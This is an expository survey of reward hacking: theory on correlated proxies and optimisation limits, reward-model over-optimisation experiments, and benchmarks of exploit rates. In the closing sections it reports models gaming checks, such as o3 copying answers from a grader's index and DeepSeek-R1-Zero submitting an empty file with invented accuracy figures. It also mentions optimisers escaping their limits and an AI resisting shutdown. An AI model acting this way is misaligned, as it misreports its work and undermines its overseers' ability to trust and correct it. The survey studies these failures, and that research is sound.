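A designer may find it easier to estimate a correlation than an average harm. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a proxy *r-correlated* if its rewards have a positive correlation r with the true rewards across the situations a reference policy encounters and the actions it takes. They count a proxy as hackable if maximising it can lead to a lower true return than the reference policy's. By this definition, the cleaning robot's proxy [1, 1, 0.999] is not hackable when the robot can clean all three rooms, because maximising it gets all three cleaned.

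One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true objective is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When everyone drives like a human, a higher average speed means less commuting time. But a policy trained to maximise average speed uses the self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

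Laidlaw and colleagues measure optimisation pressure by the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²) from the reference policy. Let μ₀(x) be the reference policy's visit count for each combination x of situation and action, rescaled so that the counts sum to one, and let μ(x) be the new policy's. Then

χ² = Σ [μ(x) − μ₀(x)]² / μ₀(x).

For single outputs, keeping the top fraction q gives a χ² divergence of 1/q − 1, so a divergence of 25 means keeping the top 1 in 26.

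To derive the guarantee, rescale both rewards to have mean zero and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Call the rescaled true reward Z and the rescaled proxy Z′. Under the reference policy, the difference Z′ − rZ has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its original standard deviation times √χ². Therefore

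proxy gain − r × true gain ≤ √[(1 − r²) × χ²],

which rearranges to

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √[(1 − r²) × χ²]).

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. With a proxy gain of 2 and a divergence of 25, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees only that the true gain is at least −0.20, so the true return might fall. A correlation of 0.99 guarantees a gain of at least 1.31. For a given proxy gain and divergence, a weaker correlation never improves the guarantee, even though the formula divides by r.

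The formula also gives how much optimisation pressure each proxy tolerates. It guarantees an improvement as long as the proxy gain divided by √χ² exceeds √(1 − r²). If proxy scores are normally distributed and the optimiser keeps only the top-scoring outputs, the limits are roughly as follows.

| Correlation | Strictest selection with a guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Top 1 in 25 |
| 0.99 | Top 1 in 500 |
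| 0.999 | Top 1 in 7,500 |

This ranking compares guarantees, and actual outcomes can come in a different order. Suppose, for the earlier example of the noisy rating and the precise proxy with a rare flaw, that true scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Proxy A, the rating, has independent normal noise and a correlation of 0.9 with the true score. Proxy B, the precise one, has a correlation of about 0.999, but a bug gives a score of 5 to one output in 10,000, whatever its quality. Keeping the top 10 per cent gives an average true score of 1.58 with A and 1.75 with B. Keeping the top 1 in 10,000 gives 3.56 with A and about zero with B, because nearly all the outputs B selects are affected by the bug. B's result is close to the worst average its guarantee allows, which is −0.10.

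The ranking also applies to only one reference policy. Average speed is a good proxy for commuting time under ordinary driving, but it would look much worse if the reference policy sometimes blocked the ramps. If the new policy does anything the reference policy never does, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee disappears. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some environments the guarantee is never above zero, even though some policy improves both the proxy and the true return.

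They tested their method by penalising divergence from a reference policy during training. Language-model developers usually penalise changes in the probabilities of actions, which works for single replies, but over many steps small changes in actions can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The table gives true returns in thousands, where higher is better.

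| Policy in the insulin simulation | True return |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy with no penalty | −599.0 |
| Best result with a penalty on action probabilities | −73.4 |
| Best result with a penalty on situations and actions visited | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

These results make the penalties look somewhat better than they would be in practice, because the researchers report the penalty weight that gave the highest true return in each case. A designer who can't measure the true return would have to choose the weight some other way, such as from an estimate of r.

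### Training against the worst case

Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Their guarantee is

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

We can derive this by splitting the true reward into a part proportional to the proxy and a part uncorrelated with it. If we measure the changes in the proxy and in the uncorrelated part in standard deviations, their squares can't add up to more than χ². So for a given χ², the more the proxy rises, the less the uncorrelated part can fall.

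With the same proxy gain of 2 and divergence of 25, the guarantee is −0.20 for r = 0.9 and 1.33 for r = 0.99, almost the same as before. The guarantee becomes positive under the same condition, so it doesn't change how much pressure each proxy tolerates. The benefit comes from searching for the policy with the best worst case. In experiments across five environments, Liu and colleagues obtained better worst-case returns than the earlier method, and their results varied less when the true correlation changed.

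They also consider a designer who knows that the true reward is a weighted sum of certain features but doesn't know the weights. Restricting the worst case to such sums rules out many implausible rewards and lets the designer see which weights would give the policy the lowest reward. But the designer still has to choose r, and the true reward can be arbitrarily bad in situations that the reference policy never visits.

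### Stopping early

The condition for a guaranteed improvement is closely related to the angle test that Karwowski and colleagues use to decide when to stop training. If r is the cosine of an angle θ, then √(1 − r²) is sin θ. Both require the proxy gain per unit of distance to exceed a threshold proportional to sin θ, but they measure distance differently.

Their rule follows from a geometric explanation of over-optimisation. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. An optimiser that raises the proxy as steeply as possible first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true return if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to slide along it, and it changes direction again at each further face. Each turn reduces the proxy gain per unit of distance, and the new direction may lower the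 true return.

Suppose the cleaning robot has three hours. The attic takes two hours and the kitchen one, and the owner values them equally. The proxy includes only the attic, so it is at an angle of 45° to the true reward. The robot starts by cleaning the kitchen once, for a true score of 1. Using the two spare hours to clean the attic raises the true score to 2. After that, more attic cleaning has to replace kitchen cleaning, and one attic cleaning takes as long as two kitchen cleanings. Once the proxy is maximised, the robot cleans the attic 1.5 times on average and never cleans the kitchen, so the true score has dropped to 1.5.

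The proxy gain per unit of distance is 1 until the time runs out and 0.45 afterwards. If the designer knows only that the true reward is within 45° of the proxy, the threshold is 0.71, and the rule stops the robot at the best point. If the designer knew the angle was at most 26°, the threshold would be 0.44, and the robot could safely maximise the proxy. A tighter bound on the angle therefore allows more optimisation.

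The rule can also stop too soon. Suppose the owner values a kitchen cleaning at only 0.2. The true reward is then within 12° of the proxy, but a designer who could rule out only angles above 45° would still stop the robot when its time ran out. The true score would be 1.2, but continuing would have raised it to 1.5.

In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every drop in the true return, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. Most runs would have had no drop even without the rule. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule may give no protection.

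### Repairing or replacing the proxy

A designer can also try to make the proxy tolerate more optimisation instead of stopping. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does this in rounds. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, and a person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy. The method then uses these comparisons to correct the reward before the next round. The reference policy doesn't need to perform well, because its main purpose is to make bad behaviour easy to recognise by contrast.

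The method favours lowering rewards because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high. This preference weakens over the rounds, so that the data can also correct rewards that are too low.

For small environments where the true return is a weighted sum of known features, a version of the method with extra exploration has an average regret per round that tends to zero. This doesn't make the original proxy safer, because the method keeps changing it. The proof also assumes that people's choices depend on the true returns, which fails if a policy learns behaviour that looks better than it is. The method also has to produce the bad behaviour before anyone can correct it, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be elsewhere.

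Neth suggests a less formal method called *chill optimisation*. The designer optimises the best available proxy until the true score starts to fall, then stops, builds a better proxy and repeats. In his two-feature example, a designer who starts from (2, 2) can optimise x until it reaches 4, where the true score is 6 and about to fall. Switching to y then raises the true score to 6.64, the best possible, which neither proxy could achieve alone.

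In general the method may end well short of the best state, and the true score can fall from the start. But the designer only has to notice whether the true score is rising or falling, not measure it. Neth acknowledges that even this is difficult when the true score depends on things nobody measures.

Delays make it harder to stop in time. In the example, if the designer notices the decline only when x has reached 4.2 instead of 4, the true score has already dropped from 6 to 4.9. It may also be unclear what caused a change in the true score. A natural disaster could lower the score while the optimisation is helping, or an unrelated improvement could hide the damage the optimisation does. Finally, the designer must be able to stop the optimisation. An AI system might resist being switched off, although Neth thinks preventing this is arguably easier than finding the ideal proxy for every state.

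### Removing the limit

None of these methods shows that one imperfect proxy is safer than another under unlimited optimisation. As q approaches zero or the χ² divergence grows, the guaranteed true score for every imperfect proxy eventually falls below any given level. If the true score has a lowest possible value, the guarantee becomes worthless once it falls below that value. Proxies with smaller errors reach this point only under stronger optimisation.

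Early stopping comes closest to an exception, because a small enough angle allows exact maximisation in a known environment. But how small the angle must be depends on the available options. If the attic took ten hours to clean instead of two, and the robot had enough time to reach the same kind of trade-off, the safe angle would shrink from 26.6° to 5.7°. A designer who doesn't know what trade-offs a more capable system will find can't calculate the safe angle in advance.

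The methods also measure optimisation pressure differently, so a proxy's tolerance under one doesn't carry over to another. A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* points out that almost any way of restraining an optimiser is the best response to some set of possible true objectives. Designers therefore have to decide which errors in the proxy they consider plausible before they can choose a restraint.

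A limited optimiser might also remove its own limit, for example by building a successor that maximises the proxy without restraint. MIRI argues that a quantilizer could avoid this if its trusted distribution gives such an action a very low probability. The 1/q bound applies to that action, but the designer has to count the harm the successor would do when estimating the trusted distribution's expected harm. That requires knowing what happens when a system optimises the proxy without limit.

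## Controlled experiments on over-optimised rewards

The theorems show what can happen to the true objective under optimisation, but not how often it happens with the reward models people train. To measure that, researchers need a second score that they trust and never optimise. They can then optimise several proxies increasingly hard and check whether the one that did best under light optimisation still does best under heavy optimisation.

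### A reward model in place of people

Human judgements are too expensive to collect in the numbers these experiments require. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to score pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning.

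The gold score first rose and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, these formulas describe the gain in gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d).

In both formulas, α governs the early rise and β the later decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. It then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, before they had collected that data. The other formula can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

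Larger reward models were better proxies. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell steadily as size increased. With α = 1, for example, a proxy with β = 0.5 peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36, and one with β = 0.4 peaks at d = 4.5 with a gain of 1.79. At d = 10, the first is 1.5 points worse than no optimisation, and the second is 0.8 points better. According to these fits, the larger proxy gives the larger gain at every d above 1, so the ranking of proxies under moderate optimisation predicts their ranking under strong optimisation.

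More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Weak evidence suggested that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons were equally robust, whether that error resulted from their size or their training data. The size of the language model mattered less than expected. One with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

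*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. The formula from the reinforcement learning experiments fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. But the true score does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among a model's outputs. Depending on the proxy's errors, the true score can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

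### Two curves that cross

Under the best-of-n formula, the better of two proxies can become the worse one as optimisation increases. The gain peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). If proxy A has α = 1 and β = 0.1, and proxy B has α = 0.6 and β = 0.04, then A's gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and B's peaks at 2.25 when d = 7.5. A has the larger gain until d ≈ 6.7, after which B does.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gain with A | Gain with B |
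|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 10 | 2.18 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 6.7 | 44 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 7.5 | 56 | 1.88 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

A has the higher peak, 2.5 against 2.25, and is better at every d below about 6.7, above which B is better. A developer who can measure the true score and stop optimising in time should choose A, but B is safer if the developer expects other people, or a later version of the system, to optimise much harder.

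These numbers are only illustrative, and the experiment stopped at d = 3.2, where A is well ahead. Reaching the crossing by best-of-n would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ samples. However, A's curve already bends more sharply at low pressure, so a developer could predict the crossing by fitting α and β to both curves, provided the formula still holds at untested pressures. Knowing only which gain is larger at low pressure would not be enough to predict it.

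### How often the true score falls

Karwowski and colleagues didn't need a gold model, because they defined the true rewards of their small simulated worlds themselves. The worlds included grids of up to 14 × 14 squares, a path along a cliff edge and random networks of up to 512 states. Each run compared ten proxies, giving 30,400 data points in all. Drops occurred in 19.3 per cent of cases, so over-optimisation was common but not the rule. That percentage depends on how the researchers generated the worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real tasks. Drops were less severe when the agents were short-sighted. At the highest pressure, the mixing result determines the order of the proxies within each run.

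Designers' mistakes may be worse than random ones. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote flawed rewards by hand for several simulated tasks. According to Karwowski and colleagues, most of these rewards led to hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton add that some settings showed a phase transition, in which behaviour shifted abruptly instead of getting gradually worse. Where that happens as agents become more capable, good results from a weak agent are little guide to how the same proxy will perform with a stronger one, and a curve fitted to the weak agent's results would not predict the collapse.

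### More comparisons or more reward models

A developer can collect more comparisons to get a proxy that tolerates more optimisation pressure, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on what this achieves. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and contains no information about any others. If true scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M answers is on average at most about σ × √(2 log 2M) above the mean. This ceiling is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37 per cent. The gain from K nats of KL divergence is also at most σ × √(2K), so the ceiling stops rising beyond about 7 nats with 600 comparisons and about 13 with 300,000.

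They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The training data came from 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs of answers for each. For every proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts. Among ten of the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks. A line in log M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, while a line in M explained 57.1 per cent. The formula still explained about 95 per cent when simulated noise reversed a third of the labels.

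So the proxies trained on more data had higher peaks. But each peak was found by using the gold score to choose the best n for that proxy, so the ranking applies to a developer who knows when to stop optimising. It doesn't establish whether the same order holds when all the proxies are optimised well past their peaks.

The other option is to train an *ensemble* of several reward models and combine their scores, for instance by taking the lowest. A bad answer then gets a high score only if every model overrates it. If three models each have an independent 10 per cent chance of overrating a bad answer, all three will overrate it only once in a thousand times. But if all three have learned from the same data to favour long answers, taking the lowest score will still favour long answers.

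Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of reward model ensembles. Coste, Anwar and colleagues found that ensembles help mitigate over-optimisation, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that they mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. These results are what we would expect if reward models share some errors but not others. An ensemble should outperform a single reward model while the optimiser is exploiting errors that only one model makes, and lose much of that advantage once the optimiser finds errors that the models share.

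### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it scores the right answer higher. Accuracy is measured before any optimisation, so comparing it with later results tests whether the ranking of reward models holds under optimisation. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that its accuracy scores predicted performance in best-of-n sampling well. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, because the result also depended on the training set-up.

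Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found only a weak link between a proxy's accuracy and the gain in gold score from training on it. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, each with 13 reward models as proxies, and ran every combination three times. A separate reward model supplied the gold score. The rank correlation between accuracy and gain stayed below 0.4 for every language model and was sometimes negative. They found similar patterns with a different gold model and with a GPT model as the judge.

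Part of the explanation is that some errors in a proxy reward help training. Reinforcement learning pushes up an answer at a rate proportional to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 0.001, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and has a probability of 0.1, and everything else earns −1. Training at first pushes up the mediocre answer about 89 times as strongly as the best one, and the policy can then settle on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 prevents this delay.

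Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long. Training on the less accurate proxy can therefore stay far ahead of training on the true reward for any practical length of time, although in their simplest setting the true reward also leads to the best answer eventually. They saw a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half a point for each could leave the model following only the easy one, whereas rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both.

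They also devised a version of accuracy that doesn't count a misranked pair as an error when the worse answer scores below the language model's current average, since training won't reinforce that answer. This usually predicted the result better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations were still weak.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested several proxies throughout training and found a reversal. The proxies were language models that pick the better of two short stories. One kind gives its verdict at once, and the other writes out its reasoning first. The researchers also trained the two kinds differently. The gold model, which has 32 billion parameters, was trained on votes on stories posted on Reddit, and the researchers used its verdicts as labels to train proxies with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The language model being trained against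 a proxy wrote two stories for each prompt, the proxy picked one, and an update made the model more likely to write stories like it. The researchers rated this model every 10 steps for about 460 steps.

The reasoning proxies were more accurate at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the language model trained with a direct-verdict proxy reached a higher peak on the gold model's ratings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning 67 per cent of head-to-head comparisons, and the lead was clearly above zero in five of the eight comparisons after accounting for statistical uncertainty. Models trained with reasoning proxies also lost more between their peak and the end of training, 130 points compared with 60. A reasoning proxy saved partway through its own training, when it was 79.2 per cent accurate, also led to better stories than a later version that was 82.3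 per cent accurate.

One run showed over-optimisation between steps 320 and 460. The rating that a tuned reasoning proxy gave the language model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the model's gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. At step 460, a model trained with an untuned version of the same proxy had a slightly higher gold rating, 542, although its peak had been far lower. This could be a crossing that the formula allows, but ten steps earlier the model trained with the tuned proxy had led by 577 to 414, so it may be noise.

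The size of the language model mattered more here than in the 2022 experiments. With a reasoning proxy of 4 billion parameters, the largest language model peaked at about step 130, the next largest peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of training. A developer who tested this proxy on a small model would have overestimated how long it was safe to train a large one.

### When the gold score is itself a model

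An experiment with a gold model measures only the gap between the proxy and that model. If both overrate the same bad answers, the gold score rises with the proxy score and the plot doesn't show the harm. This is a serious limitation because reward models often have similar architectures and training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned that correlation between reward models might stop their results from applying in real settings, and that their experiments don't capture any gap between the labels and what people want.

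One of the paper's examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and the damage it does to passing vehicles. Its gold score was higher, at 0.55, even though "A sponge" is the correct answer.

The story-writing experiment has the same weakness. Raychev and colleagues report that their gold model agreed with the Reddit votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs, but people wrote those stories, not a heavily optimised language model. In one setting, 94 per cent of the highest-rated model's stories began with the same line. The gold model compared stories two at a time, so it could not penalise this repetition.

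A different, larger model also judged two of the eight comparisons. In one, the gold ratings implied that the direct-verdict side should win 68 per cent of the time, but it won 17 of 40. In the other, they implied 82 per cent, and it won 25 of 40. The combined result, 42 of 80, is too close to even to confirm the advantage. The gold model was itself a direct-verdict model from the same family as the proxies, so part of the lead may reflect preferences the models share. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accuracy can fail to predict how the gold model scores the outcome of training, but weaker evidence about which kind of proxy produces better stories.

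### Rewards that check the answer

Programming tasks allow a more trustworthy gold score, because researchers can run a program on a complete set of tests. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model with 14 billion parameters on about 3,200 problems. The proxy was the share of tests passed in an incomplete set with known loopholes. That share rose to 0.86, while the share passed in the complete set peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

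At step 100, the proxy looked successful by both measures. The researchers found an earlier warning by asking the model about a fixed set of solutions at each stage of training. They asked whether each solution was correct, whether the proxy would accept it, and what would explain any difference. The model's scores on these questions rose before hacking became frequent, and predicted later hacking better than the current rate of hacking did. When the researchers switched the reward to the complete tests, open hacking declined but the scores stayed high, and hacking returned quickly once they restored the proxy. A low rate of hacking under light optimisation pressure is therefore a poor basis for ranking two proxies, even when the gold score is reliable.

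Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed why the proxy and the truth diverge in this kind of training, where an automatic *verifier* accepts or rejects each answer. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p × (1 − q). Suppose training raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The average reward, p, rises by 60%, but the share of correct answers falls from 0.45 to 0.40.

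The ratio of wrong accepted answers to right ones grows or shrinks according to the sign of

L + q × D.

D is never negative, and it is larger when the directions in which wrong and right accepted answers pull the model's parameters differ more. D is multiplied by q, so wrong answers reinforce themselves as they become more common. L can be positive or negative. It is positive if changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones also tend to favour wrong accepted answers over right ones.

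So counting a verifier's errors at the start doesn't show which of two verifiers is safer. Suppose D = 1 for both. The first has q = 0.2 and L = −0.3, for a total of −0.1, so its share of wrong answers is shrinking. The second has q = 0.01 and L = 0.1, for a total of 0.11, so its share is growing, though it is only a twentieth as large. L and D change as the model changes, so the formula gives only the current direction and can't predict the eventual share of wrong answers for either verifier.

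A developer also cannot rank verifiers from their reward curves. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record, including every answer, reward and gradient, has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, because training never uses the answers' actual correctness. Only outside information can distinguish the two cases. They adjusted the training using audits, which reveal whether particular accepted answers are correct. In their language-model experiment, the verifier's reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed this.

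### Lawyerly answers

Training can also raise a proxy reward without improving the true reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy scored each answer on its number of citations, number of legal terms and length, with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. The true reward was 1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no verdict. Over 476 training steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero.

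The line is flat even though the model's behaviour changed greatly. On 320 test questions, it gave a verdict 90 per cent of the time before training and 10.9 per cent afterwards. As a result, the share it answered correctly fell from 50 per cent to 7.2 per cent, and the share it answered wrongly fell from 40 per cent to 3.7 per cent. The average true reward therefore fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03. A user who needs an answer would call this a collapse, but someone who thinks a wrong answer is as harmful as a right one is useful would see only a small loss.

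Sahoo and Shenk argue that declining to commit is the best response to a proxy that doesn't penalise it. A length limit could also explain their data. The software cut off every answer at 256 tokens (word fragments), but the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that point. By the second half of training the average answer was 250 tokens long, so there was often no room for the verdict that was supposed to come last. A longer limit would separate the two explanations, but they had not tried one. They also tested only one proxy, so the experiment can't show whether a ranking of proxies survives optimisation. It does show that a proxy can fail without the early improvement that usually makes over-optimised proxies look trustworthy.

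### Optimising the prompt instead of the model

All these training experiments change a model's parameters. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, kept the parameters fixed and optimised the instructions given to the model. Their method tries a set of instructions on a batch of tasks, then passes the answers and rewards to a second, more capable model and prompts it to improve the instructions. They compared this method with reinforcement learning on the same language model in three settings, each with a proxy reward and a true reward.

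In the first setting, the model answered multiple-choice questions, half of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The proxy rewarded the hinted answer on those questions and the correct answer on the rest. A model that followed every hint and answered the other questions correctly would get a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 0.5, while a model that answered every question correctly would get a proxy score of 0.5 and a true score of 1. In the second setting, the proxy rewarded agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI, but not with those of sceptical users. In the third, the model had to build a chain of linked words and criticise its own work, and it could raise its score by leaving out the criticism.

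The optimised instructions generally increased hacking and lowered the true reward, so leaving the model's parameters unchanged didn't make the proxies safe. But the instructions often described the hack in plain language, and an automatic monitor detected hacks more reliably from these instructions than from the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. When the researchers had a language model delete the passages describing the hack, the proxy reward fell and the true reward rose. These results are limited because most of the prompt-optimisation runs included an explicit request for hacks, and in the main test of deletion the editing model knew which hack to remove.

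Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the language model before its reward levelled off, so the number of calls is a poor measure for comparing optimisation pressure between the two methods. Each setting also had only one proxy, so it remains unclear whether a proxy that is safer under one method would be safer under the other. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes how a small amount of prompt optimisation can raise a proxy score without improving what the proxy is meant to measure. In a study by Wahi, one revision of a prompt raised the agreement between a model's explanations and the expected ones from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The revised prompt made the model imitate the expected wording, but the model's precision in finding defects did not improve.

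## Gaming of rewards and tests by AI systems in use

People who evaluate a released model give it tasks, record what it does, and look for signs that it got its score without doing the work. They usually have no trusted second score like those in the controlled experiments, and they can't repeat the training with a different reward.

Wang and colleagues sort the known forms of gaming by what the model exploits. In the simplest form, the model gives raters surface features they tend to like, such as long answers, agreement, politeness and neat formatting. If only the final answer counts, a model can guess it and make up the reasoning. It can also exploit the blind spots of a particular judge, for example by concealing errors. With the right tools, it can alter the tests or the logs. Wang and colleagues expect models to move from the first kind of gaming towards the last as they become more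 capable.

### Exploit rates in tool-using models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek gamed their tasks. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Each model worked in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. Every task could be solved honestly, but the sandbox also contained shortcuts of a kind common in public benchmarks, such as a file of precomputed answers or a checking script that the model could read. The instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring.

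Thaman scored each run in two ways. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the correct output, and a program applied fixed rules to the run's log to find exploits, such as reading the answer file, editing the scoring script or faking an intermediate result. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It discovered the grader's index and copied the answers in two steps, while doing the task honestly takes about eight. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small predictive model. It read the checking script, inferred that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

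The table shows seven of the 13 models. The exploit rate is the percentage of runs with at least one exploit.

| Model | Standard tasks solved (%) | Exploit rate, standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, harder tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
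| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The two DeepSeek models are the most informative pair because they share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Other details of the later training also differed, so Thaman treats the gap between the models as strong evidence about the two training methods as a whole, not about reinforcement learning alone.

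Thaman made only about 275 observations of each model, so V3's rate corresponds to about two exploits and R1-Zero's to about 38. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. The breakdown by type of task is harder to trust. It gives V3 a rate of between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent on each of four types, but there were only about 69 observations per type, so even one exploit would be a rate of 1.4 per cent.

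More capable models didn't always exploit more. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks and had no recorded exploits, while o3 solved almost as many and had one of the highest exploit rates. All 13 exploit rates rose on harder versions of the tasks, which kept the same shortcuts but increased the median honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. The order of the models hardly changed, but the ratio of R1-Zero's rate to V3's fell from 23 to about six. A model's low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to its rate on hard ones.

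### What counts as gaming

The reported rates exclude any exploits that the rules miss. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. But zero misses in 50 runs is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6 per cent, which is higher than the standard exploit rates of eight of the 13 models. Thaman therefore describes the reported rates as lower bounds.

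Studies also define gaming differently. Thaman counted o3's copied answers as an exploit even though they were correct. In their coding experiment, Beigi and colleagues counted code as a hack only if it passed the flawed tests and failed the complete ones, so o3's correct answers wouldn't have counted. Thaman also describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests no honest program can pass, so every pass counts as gaming. The same model could have very different gaming rates in the three studies even if it behaved the same way in each.

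*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety but did not pool their results because the tasks, judges and attack conditions differed too much. The number of attempts alone can greatly change the result. A model with a 1 per cent chance of gaming a task on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of gaming it at least once in 100 attempts. The review also discusses a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, on models that exploited the scoring system or visible tests instead of completing the task. It treats these cases as examples of what can happen under particular conditions, not as estimates of how often it happens.

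Tests of finished models also don't vary optimisation pressure in the theorems' sense. Training is over, and developers rarely publish how long it lasted or which rewards they used. If one model games more than another, the cause could be a worse reward, longer training on the same reward, or a greater ability to find shortcuts.

### Closing the loopholes

Thaman also ran the tasks in a version of the sandbox with fewer loopholes. This is close to a direct comparison of two proxies, because the models and tasks stayed the same and only the checking and the available files changed. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. (The 13 standard rates average 4.6 per cent, so the 6.5 figure must reflect a different mix or weighting of runs.) Protecting the files involved in grading and rejecting badly formed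 output was the most effective single measure, and cut exploits by 41.5 per cent. Restricting file access cut them by 36.9 per cent. Once the index file was out of reach, o3 solved the log task without cheating.

So the models could do most of the work without cheating, and the loopholes had added little to their measured success. But Thaman didn't train any model against the improved version. A model in training has many more attempts to find any remaining gaps, and each successful exploit makes it more likely to use them again.

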